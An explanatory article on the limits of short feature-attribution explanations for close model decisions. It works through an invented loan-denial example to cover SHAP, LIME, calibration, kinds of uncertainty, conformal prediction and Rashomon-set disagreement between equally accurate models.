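# Uncertain model decisions and the limits of short explanations

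## Short explanations and the uncertainty behind a decision

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to decide whether to grant a loan, flag a scan or inspect a tax return. The model gives each case a score, and the decision depends on whether that score is above or below a threshold. Few people can follow the arithmetic inside a large model, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that briefly explain why a case came out as it did. These short explanations leave things out, which may do no harm when the case is easy. When the case is close, a short explanation can lead readers to believe that a few reasons settled it, even though, by the model's own numbers, it could almost as easily have gone the other way.

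### A loan denied at 0.52

In an invented example, a credit model gives an applicant a 0.52 probability of default (failing to repay). The lender's threshold is 0.50, so it denies the loan. The model uses twelve features (items of information about the applicant), and their contributions add up in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0.50, positive above that and negative below.

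| Item | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline, before any feature | −0.60 |
| Card balances close to the limit | +0.40 |
| Late payment in the past year | +0.35 |
| Short credit history | +0.30 |
| High debt relative to income | +0.25 |
| Several recent credit applications | +0.20 |
| Loan amount, loan term, loan purpose, time at address, number of open accounts | +0.08 each |
| Savings | −0.70 |
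| Steady income | −0.52 |
| Total | +0.08 |

The baseline corresponds to a probability of denial of about 0.35. Ten features push the applicant towards denial by a total of 1.90 in log-odds, and two push towards approval by 1.22. Added to the baseline, these contributions give log-odds of 0.08, or a probability of 0.52. The threshold is at log-odds 0, so the margin of denial is only as large as any one of the five smallest contributions. Removing the loan term's contribution would put the applicant exactly at the threshold.

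A short explanation of this denial could be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the score: card balances +0.40, late payment +0.35, credit history +0.30, debt +0.25. Without the numbers, it becomes a rationale: "We denied your application because of high card balances, a late payment, a short credit history and high debt relative to income." Where the law requires lenders to give reasons, applicants usually see something closer to the rationale.

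For a self-explanation, the decision-maker would have to be a language model rather than the credit model. It would read the application, answer "deny" and give reasons for its own answer, perhaps that the card balances and the late payment outweigh the savings. (The step-by-step text that a language model may write before its answer is called its chain of thought.) Lenders could also have a language model rewrite the credit model's attribution in friendlier prose, but it would then be giving a rationale for another model's decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such retellings can over-interpret the numbers, omit some of them or invent causal claims.

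### What LIME and SHAP compute

SHAP and LIME appear throughout the literature on feature attribution. The applicant's twelve numbers are the kind SHAP produces. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the model's average output, the best guess before anyone knows anything about the applicant. SHAP then adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output.

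In most models, that change depends on which features were added earlier. Suppose card balances add 0.30 to the log-odds when they enter before the late payment and 0.50 when they enter after it, because the model treats the two together as worse than their separate effects combined. Since neither order is the right one, SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives card balances +0.40. Twelve features have 479,001,600 orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample or uses a shortcut specific to the type of model.

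The baseline plus the exact SHAP values of all the features equals the model's output for the case. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing up the output has this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows from one model to the next never gets a smaller value.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the case. Each copy has parts switched off at random, such as words in a text or patches in an image. LIME then fits a small linear model to the results, making copies closer to the original count more. The small model uses at most K features, a limit set in advance, and its weights are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it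 and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

A LIME explanation is already short because K limits how many features it includes. SHAP produces all twelve numbers, and whoever writes the letter to the applicant chooses which to leave out. The two methods' numbers also mean different things. Lundberg and Lee point out that with LIME's usual settings, the weights may not add up to the model's output.

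### Faithful explanations and calibrated scores

An explanation is faithful when it reflects how the model behaves on the case in question. If the explanation ranks card balances first, changing them should move the applicant's score more than changing the loan term does.

An explanation can be convincing, which researchers call plausibility, without being faithful to the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that marks the "important" words in a text, choosing random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it because they would distrust the silly-looking explanations, even though every explanation is false about the model. Better user performance therefore doesn't prove that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also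 argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition, which is why they would judge it by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

There is a more basic reason to doubt a language model's explanations of its own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model produces these explanations by the same process that produces its answers, without access to any record of how it reached them. This doesn't settle how informative the explanations are in practice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other models predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, a real gain that still left most of the errors uncorrected.

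Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If the lender's model is calibrated, about 52 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.52 will default. The lender can check calibration only across many applicants, because any one applicant either repays or defaults.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Even a calibrated 0.52 can describe two different situations. The lender may have seen thousands of applicants like this one, about half of whom defaulted, or it may have seen only six. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the standard names for these two kinds of uncertainty, with an example of each, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has, because the inputs do not determine the outcome, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, as when someone who knows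 no Swahili is asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That person would give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate two groups that overlapped before, which removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, also acknowledges this. "Aleatoric" therefore means irreducible given a particular set of features. If the lender asked for a rent history, some of the aleatoric uncertainty about the applicant might disappear.

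Epistemic uncertainty also poses a problem, because more data does not always reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region and the question concerns another. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty, but one observation from the second removes it entirely. A lender that observes repayment only on the loans it grants is in a similar position. It may learn little from another million granted loans about the kind of applicant it always turns down, but it would learn more from a few trial loans to such applicants.

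Researchers disagree on how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* sets out several definitions that contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed the options to two models, one giving a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) calls the existing discussion incoherent and attributes this to a two-way split that is too coarse for all the quantities people want to discuss. The blog post recommends keeping the two words as rough labels and stating exactly which quantity was measured, which seems right.

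An ambiguous input is a different problem because it allows more than one defensible answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues use hate speech as their example. People with different backgrounds label the same post differently and give different reasons, and several of their readings can be valid. In the loan case, an application form with "income: 4,000" and no indication of whether that is per month or per quarter would be ambiguous. The lender could resolve this by asking the applicant, but not by adding more training data.

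### Four things a short explanation can hide

The applicant's letter lists card balances, late payment, credit history and debt. It leaves out several other facts, and each has to be measured in a different way.

The four reasons don't show how uncertain the outcome was. If the model is calibrated, 48 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.48 would have repaid, yet an applicant with a score of 0.95 could have the same four main reasons. Cresswell (2025) raises this problem for LIME and similar methods in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. These methods use the single predicted value and ignore the model's uncertainty, so an explanation of a doubtful prediction may convey false confidence. To find out how uncertain the outcome is, the lender has to compare predictions with what past borrowers did.

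The applicant also can't tell from the letter that another, equally good model might have approved the loan. Suppose the lender retrains its model on a slightly different sample of past loans and gets the same error rate, but a score of 0.49 for this applicant. The two models differ by only 0.12 in log-odds on this case, but the decision flips. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Someone has to train the alternative models and score the applicant with them to find such disagreements, because studying the deployed model more closely won't reveal them.

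The list of reasons may itself be partly due to chance. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and Cresswell cites evidence that its ranking of features shifts with the random noise and with the number of copies. Debt (+0.25) and recent credit applications (+0.20) are close enough that two runs of a noisy method could each put a different one in fourth place, even with the model and the 0.52 unchanged. This is called explanation multiplicity, where repeated runs of one procedure give several valid but different explanations of one decision. Repeating the procedure and comparing the lists can reveal it. With language models, the answer may also change between runs, which complicates the comparison. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this instability from disagreement between LIME and SHAP, since the two methods rest on different assumptions and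 can differ even when both are faithful.

The letter also leaves out eight of the twelve factors, including the only two in the applicant's favour, savings and steady income, so the reader can't tell that anything supported the application. The lender can compute this loss of information by comparing the four listed reasons with the full attribution, without new models or repayment records.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. A program with no random step will print the same twelve contributions every time, even for an applicant whose repayment is unpredictable. An applicant at 0.95, whom every good model would turn down, can still get a different fourth reason on each run. Printing all twelve contributions restores what was left out but does not show what a neighbouring model would have decided. So a single "confidence" figure beside the explanation cannot cover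 all four problems.

### What practitioners asked for in 2020

People wanted to see a model's uncertainty alongside its reasons before the current generation of language models existed. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a day-long workshop with 33 participants from five countries, including developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. Every definition of explainability that the groups produced included the idea of summarising the model in digestible pieces. Some participants also wanted explanations to include predictive uncertainty. One, from a healthcare organisation, said that clinicians need to know how confident a diagnostic model is because some diseases are much better understood than others, and that ideally clinicians would set the threshold for predicting a rare disease themselves. The same participant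 had found uncertainty hard to quantify and communicate. For mortgages, Bhatt and colleagues suggested showing the human approver which applicants, or which of an applicant's features, the model was unsure about.

These are opinions from one workshop, but later trials suggest that the difficulty of communicating uncertainty was not exaggerated. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), some participants confused the uncertainty band on a chart with the forecast itself. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a test in which five medical experts saw uncertainty scores beside a model's classifications of blood cells. The experts still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong.

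## Measuring how uncertain a decision is

The lender should measure the uncertainty before drafting the letter to the applicant, because the results may change the decision the letter has to explain.

### Checking calibration near the threshold

To check calibration, the lender counts the defaults among past applicants who scored near 0.52, using only applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom the model did not train on. Suppose 88 of 200 such applicants defaulted. That is 44%, so scores in this range are 8 percentage points too high. The corrected score of 0.44 is below the threshold of 0.50, so the lender should approve the loan, even though it could have written a letter giving four reasons for denying it.

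With 200 cases, the standard error of the 44% is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 51%. The interval excludes 52%, so the score is probably too high, but it includes 50%, so the lender can't be quite sure that the applicant belongs below the threshold. The lender may also struggle to find 200 cases, because it sees repayment only on the loans it granted. Loans from a period with a looser threshold would help.

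An error like this can have little effect on the expected calibration error, the usual single measure of calibration for a whole model. To compute it, the lender sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If the 200 applicants near 0.52 are among 10,000 and all the other scores are accurate, the 8-point gap adds only 0.16 points to the total, so the lender has to check calibration around its own threshold.

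Some corrections cannot fix the problem. Temperature scaling, one of the most common, divides the log-odds by a single number T that the developer fits on held-out cases. The applicant's log-odds are +0.08, and dividing by any positive number leaves them positive, so temperature scaling could never reverse this denial. Platt scaling also adds a constant, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, so either could move 0.52 to 0.44. (Venn-Abers prediction, a related method, gives an interval of probabilities instead of one corrected figure.)

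The correction lowers the applicant's score from +0.08 to −0.24 in log-odds. The baseline and the twelve contributions still add up to +0.08, so the attribution explains a score the lender no longer uses. The lender can recompute the attribution for the corrected score or show the correction as a separate line of −0.32.

### Splitting the uncertainty with an ensemble

Suppose the check had found no error and the score had stayed at 0.52. The lender still wouldn't know how much the score depends on the particular sample of past loans used to train the model. It could find out with an ensemble, a group of models trained the same way on different samples or from different random starting points.

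The standard calculation uses entropy. For a probability p of default, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a yes-or-no decision is 1 bit at p = 0.50, like a fair coin toss, and 0 when the outcome is certain. For an ensemble, total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same plain averages for a finite set of models.

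If every model gives a probability of 0.50, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models give 0 and half give 1, the average is still 0.50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

The lender retrains its model five times and scores the applicant with each version:

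| Model | Probability of default | Decision | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | Deny | 0.9988 |
| 2 | 0.47 | Approve | 0.9974 |
| 3 | 0.55 | Deny | 0.9928 |
| 4 | 0.49 | Approve | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.51 | Deny | 0.9997 |

The average prediction is 0.508, with an entropy of 0.9998 bits. The five models' entropies average 0.9977 bits, so the epistemic part is only about 0.002 bits. Retraining can still change the decision, since two of the five models approve the loan.

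This happens because entropy is almost flat between 0.47 and 0.55, while the decision changes at 0.50. Suppose a second applicant has scores of 0.92, 0.87, 0.95, 0.89 and 0.91. These scores are just as widely spread as the first applicant's, and all five models deny the loan. The epistemic part is now about 0.007 bits, three times as large, even though this decision isn't at risk from retraining. A lender that used this number to choose which of the two cases to review would wrongly choose the second.

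*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, along with other objections, a more general form of this one, that the same spread around a different average gives a different epistemic value. It uses variance instead, so the epistemic part is the variance of the members' predictions. This is 0.0007 for both applicants, which fixes the inconsistency but still doesn't account for the threshold. The square root, or standard deviation, is more useful because it is in the same units as the score. The five predictions have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and their average is only 0.8 points above the threshold.

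So the lender has to report the distance to the threshold as well as the entropy. For this applicant, it could record an average score of 0.508 against a threshold of 0.50, a standard deviation of 0.027 across retrained models, and two approvals out of five. A real check should use more than five models. Even then, retraining one type of model covers only part of the Rashomon set.

Bickford Smith and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. They argue that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and the loss from getting it wrong, and they define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Entropy is the right measure when the task is to state a probability, but not for the lender, who has to say yes or no.

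Suppose a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. The lender should then deny applicants whose probability of default is above 0.20. An applicant at 0.21 is a near tie and one at 0.40 is a clear denial, but entropy is higher for the clear denial (0.97 bits) than for the near tie (0.74 bits). Expected loss is higher for the near tie. If turning away a good customer costs 1, the expected loss is 0.79 for denying the applicant at 0.21 and 0.60 for denying the one at 0.40. The expected loss of the better decision is highest exactly at the threshold, where it is 0.80.

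### How far to trust the split

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the entropy split follows directly from the chain rule of entropy. Researchers accept this arithmetic but dispute whether the two parts measure what they are named for.

A small epistemic part may only show that the models resemble one another. Young tested this on a noisier version of the two-region problem, with training data from the first region only. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), regardless of how long the models trained. The estimate from ensembles of eight small neural networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. All eight networks had learned the same hedged answer, so they barely disagreed, even though they had learned nothing about the second region. Calibration checks don't catch this either, because the hedged answer is perfectly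 calibrated.

Young designed the problem to make the failure complete, and few real datasets will be so extreme. Still, the 0.002 bits show only that the five models agree closely, which is little evidence that the lender has enough data on people like this applicant.

Methods may also fail to separate the two parts in practice. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments on a wide range of methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The epistemic estimates predicted noise in human labels about as well as the aleatoric ones. If the two estimates rank cases almost identically, telling a reader that the uncertainty is "mostly epistemic" adds very little information.

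There is some evidence, though, that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a different kind of model on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with records of how far annotators disagreed. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.78 with that disagreement, while the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors. On a dataset without such records, the epistemic estimate still tracked errors, but the aleatoric estimate could not be checked against annotator disagreement, which makes the split harder to trust there.

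*probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty, lists alternative measures based on variance, distances between distributions, and scoring rules. These measures can give different values for the same case.

Even an imperfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty may help to decide which cases to explain. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) added noise to inputs and measured how stable SHAP's ranking of features was, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. With random forests (ensembles of decision trees), dropping the half of the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised average stability from 0.821 to 0.937 on a dataset of dry beans and from 0.879 to 0.965 on one of rice varieties. On wine quality, where the labels are subjective, it rose only from 0.740 to 0.777.

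They also replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values. The model's output changed much more for low-uncertainty cases than for high-uncertainty ones, which they take as a sign that the explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low. This inference is weaker because a confident prediction also has more room to change. The stability result is still a good reason to measure uncertainty first, because a list of reasons is more likely to change with small changes in the input when the model has little information to go on.

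### Conformal prediction sets

An ensemble shows how much the score varies. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of outcomes that past cases do not rule out at a chosen error rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction. In the loan example it would work as follows:

1. The lender sets aside 999 past applicants with known outcomes whom the model did not train on, and chooses an error rate of 10%.
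2. For each of them, it computes one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a 0.30 probability of default, an applicant who repaid gets 0.30 and one who defaulted gets 0.70. High values mark outcomes that the model thought unlikely.
3. It sorts the 999 values and takes the 900th smallest, which is 90% of 999 + 1. Suppose this cut-off is 0.61.
4. For a new applicant, it tries each outcome in turn and keeps those with a value of at most 0.61. For the applicant at 0.52, default has a value of 0.48 and repayment has 0.52, so the set contains both.

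One outcome supports "deny" and the other supports "approve", so the set supports both decisions.

The method relies on the new applicant coming from the same source as the other 999, so that any order of the thousand values is equally probable. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. When it holds, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900. The condition fails if the 999 are all people the lender gave loans to and the new applicant is someone it would normally reject.

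The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average over many applicants and many possible calibration samples, but not for any particular applicant. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that coverage for particular kinds of case can be unacceptably poor even when the average is right. Coverage can also differ between social groups. A lender can prevent this by calibrating each group separately, but Cresswell notes that this makes the sets larger on average and leaves fewer cases for each calibration.

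The average is particularly easy to misread when there are only two possible outcomes. A set with both outcomes is always right, so all the errors fall on the other sets. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of set's correctness a tautology. If 400 of 1,000 applicants get both outcomes and 600 get one, 90% coverage means 100 errors, all among the 600, so about 17% of those 600 predictions are wrong.

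*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to 90% for predicting preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, but 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both outcomes. A set containing both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors were among the remaining 27.3%. If coverage was exactly 90%, more than a third of these definite predictions were wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues calculate error rates for single-outcome sets, which is what someone given a definite prediction needs to know.

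A prediction set that contains both outcomes undermines an explanation that supports only one. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set does not indicate which member is more credible. A letter that lists four reasons for expecting default leaves the applicant thinking that the model had ruled out repayment, when the 90% prediction set still included it. An accurate letter would say that the model could not separate the two outcomes, mention the savings and steady income alongside the four reasons, and explain that the threshold determined the decision.

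Another option is to have a person decide the uncertain cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the system acts alone only if the set contains exactly one outcome, and passes all other cases to a person. For those cases, the letter would have to give that person's reasons, since the model's four reasons no longer explain the decision.

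Sets can also be empty. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an unfamiliar case and a two-outcome set as a sign of an ambiguous one. That interpretation can be wrong with the simple values used here. If the cut-off had been 0.45, the values for both outcomes would have exceeded it, and the applicant would have received an empty set just for being close to 0.50. Sending both kinds of set to a person avoids having to distinguish unfamiliar cases from ambiguous ones.

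The set also depends on the error rate the lender accepts. At 20%, the cut-off might fall to 0.50 and leave only "default" in the set. The lender should choose the rate before looking at the case. Otherwise, it could adjust the rate until the set agreed with the letter.

### Inputs on which people disagree

A loan eventually ends in repayment or default, so the lender can check a prediction against the outcome. In many other tasks the labels come from people, and people disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies how this disagreement affects calibration. One of its datasets, ChaosNLI, has 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

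Developers usually reduce such judgements to the majority label. If 60 people choose "implies" and 40 choose "leaves it open", a model that answers "implies" counts as right on every such pair. Calibrating to majority labels therefore pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, although 40 of 100 people would reject the answer. Readers will take this confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, but it is the probability that the answer matches the majority label.

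Tao and colleagues show this with artificial data in which one group of cases always splits 70 to 30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. The error rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have seen only the improvement. The fitted T was 0.62, and dividing by a number below 1 makes predictions more extreme.

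The same method did better on ChaosNLI. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model trained for this task, it reduced the error against randomly drawn labels from 27.79% to 10.55%, so calibrating to the majority was better than not calibrating. But the error fell to 2.82% when Tao and colleagues replaced each majority label with one annotator's judgement, drawn at random. This requires a record of what individual annotators said, but not 100 labels per item. Even with only the majority labels, softening them by the model's average uncertainty reduced the error to 4.16%.

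These are still averages over many items. Finding out whether people split 60 to 40 on a particular pair requires asking many people about that pair. Sampling a language model's answers repeatedly is cheaper, but it measures how much the model's answers vary, which may differ from how much people's answers vary.

Vote shares also need to be checked against the correct answers when a question has one. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the condition that if 60% of annotators choose an option, that option should be correct on 60% of the questions with the same split. For example, doctors might vote 60 to 40 that certain scans show disease, and later biopsies might nearly always confirm it. The 60% would then understate the probability of disease. Hate speech labels have no comparable test, so the split itself should be reported.

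Disagreement between annotators also weakens conformal prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the usual coverage may fail when labels are ambiguous. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on skin conditions in which sets calibrated on majority labels fell short of the intended coverage by up to 10%. Monte Carlo conformal prediction addresses this by entering each calibration case several times with different annotators' labels, so that minority opinions also affect the cut-off.

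## Checking whether equally accurate models decide and explain alike

Two of the lender's five retrained models would have approved the applicant. All five are the same type of model, so the lender still doesn't know what other equally accurate models would have decided. Some might also approve the loan, and others might deny it, but mainly for a reason the letter leaves out.

### The Rashomon set

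The lender first has to settle which models count as equally accurate. Let H be a family of models, such as all scorecards that award whole-number points. L(h) is the error rate of model h, and h* is the model in the family with the lowest error rate. For a margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}.

If the best scorecard misclassifies 20% of applicants and the margin is 1 percentage point, the set contains every scorecard that misclassifies at most 21%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "Rashomon effect" in machine learning to the statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 2001. He used it for when several models fit the data equally well but suggest different accounts of what produced the data. The formal definition with a margin came later.

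No rule fixes the margin, but the size of the test set can help guide the choice. With 2,000 test cases and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a margin of 1 point includes models that are barely distinguishable from the best one on that test. A much wider margin includes models that are probably worse, and an applicant has little reason to complain that a worse model would have approved the loan.

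Researchers can list the whole set for a few simple families, such as small decision trees. For other families, they train many models and keep those within the margin. This sample can show that good models disagree about an applicant, but it can't show that they all agree, because a model nobody trained might decide differently.

### How many decisions are in dispute

A simple measure is the share of test cases on which at least two models in the set give different decisions. Researchers call this "ambiguity", but the term doesn't refer to ambiguous inputs, and "share of disputed cases" describes the measure better.

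The applicant's case is disputed because three models deny the loan and two approve it. A case that 99 models deny and one approves also counts as disputed. Adding models can therefore raise the share of disputed cases but never lower it, so the lender should always report how many models it compared. The chance that two randomly chosen models agree is a useful second figure. It is 98% for the 99-to-1 case but only 40% for the applicant's, since four of the ten pairs of models agree.

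Singh and Castillo (2026) report both figures in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases, each with 43 features, and searched for simple scoring systems that could replace the tool. They tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019, whose records for the following five years were complete. Their pool held 78 scoring systems, all within 1 percentage point of the best error rate found in training.

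The 78 systems all gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people and split on the other 30% or so. Two systems drawn at random still agreed 91% of the time. In many of the split cases, only a minority of the systems gave a different prediction from the rest.

The agreement could have been much lower. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone tested. Singh and Castillo use this to derive the lowest possible average agreement. Their plain scoring systems were wrong about roughly 35% of the people tested, and for 78 models with that error rate, the minimum is 54%. The actual models agreed far more often because they mostly made the same mistakes.

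The disputed cases tended to lie close to the threshold, even though the 78 systems gave the features very different weights. A lender can therefore use a score near the threshold as an easy early warning that other good models might disagree. But the pool may understate the disagreement, because Singh and Castillo admitted only systems in which adverse features never lowered the risk score and error rates were similar across groups, which excluded some models that might have decided differently. They also caution that the results come from one jurisdiction and one family of simple models.

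Neural networks can disagree more. Their training depends on chance through the starting weights, the order in which the network sees the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Apicella and colleagues varied these one at a time and then all together, training 100 networks for each setting on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point between networks, but the networks disagreed on up to about half of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, they typically disagreed on less than 20%.

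On the tabular data, changing only the starting weights generally gave the smallest Rashomon sets but the highest share of disputed cases. Changing the order of the data or the dropout gave larger sets whose members agreed more. So the lender learns little about disputes from counting the good models, and it may miss many disputes if it only reshuffles the training data to look for them. This study has not yet passed peer review, and it covers only two network designs.

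### The same decision on different grounds

Models that all deny an application can do so for different reasons. The overlap between two models' lists of top k features is the number of features on both lists divided by k. Suppose the top four features behind the deployed model's denial are card balances, late payment, credit history and debt, while another model's are card balances, late payment, recent credit applications and loan amount. Two of the four match, so the overlap is 0.5.

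Apicella and colleagues computed this overlap only for pairs of networks that gave the same answer for a case, which separates differences in the grounds for a decision from differences in the decision itself. On the tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally had the lowest overlap, but the pattern was weaker for images. They warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside, since an attribution shows only indirectly how a network works.

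The attribution method may create some of the differences. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested for this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using models that predict California house prices and red wine quality. They trained 85 models for each task and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. SHAP's top feature for the same case differed between two models only 10% of the time for houses and 12% for wines.

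They then changed the top features slightly and recorded how far the predictions moved. If a difference between two explanations is real, each model should be especially sensitive to the feature that its own explanation ranks first. This was not the case for 76% of the differences on houses and 66% of those on wines. LIME almost always gave every model the same top feature, but the experiment can't show whether one feature really dominates or LIME smooths over differences between models.

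The percentages come from two prediction tasks with at most 11 features, so they may not carry over to loans, but lenders can still use the test. If two good models seem to deny an applicant for different reasons, the lender can change the value of each disputed feature in both models and see whether the scores respond differently.

### Why no ranking can suit every good model

Disagreement over reasons is especially likely when features are collinear, which means that they are so closely correlated that one can partly stand in for the other. Income and debt-to-income ratio are an example. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, put the strength of their correlation in lending data at about 0.7 to 0.85. They prove that when good models order such features differently, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

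- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same ranking for every model.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose two near-optimal models rank the features in opposite orders. Model A gives income more importance, and model B gives the ratio more.
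2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Say it is income.
3. A stable ranking then puts income first for model B as well.
4. A ranking that is faithful to model B has to put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. If step 2 had put the ratio first, the same contradiction would arise with model A.

Caraker and colleagues state this for importance across all applicants. The same steps work for one applicant's attributions if two good models rank them differently.

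Their solution is to give up completeness and report a tie between income and the ratio. This requires a slightly weaker definition of "faithful", under which an explanation must only avoid reversing a model's order. Under the strict definition, a tie is also unfaithful to both models, because each ranks one feature above the other.

The theorem requires only one pair of models that rank the features in opposite orders, so it doesn't show how often the order changes. If two features are perfectly interchangeable, their order changes about half the time. Swapping their roles in any model produces an equally accurate model with their importance reversed, and nothing in retraining favours either version.

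Income and debt-to-income ratio are not perfectly interchangeable, and small differences between features can greatly change how often retraining reverses their order. Caraker and colleagues simulated pairs of features with a correlation of 0.7. Retraining reversed the order about half the time when the two features had equal effects on the outcome, 19% of the time when the effects differed by 0.1, and never when they differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, their results conflict. When the effects differed by 0.2, the order reversed 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

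They describe the choice between income and the ratio as a coin flip, which seems too strong. In their own credit example, none of the reasons for denial changed between models at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. A lender can't infer how often reasons will change from the correlation alone, and has to retrain its model to measure it.

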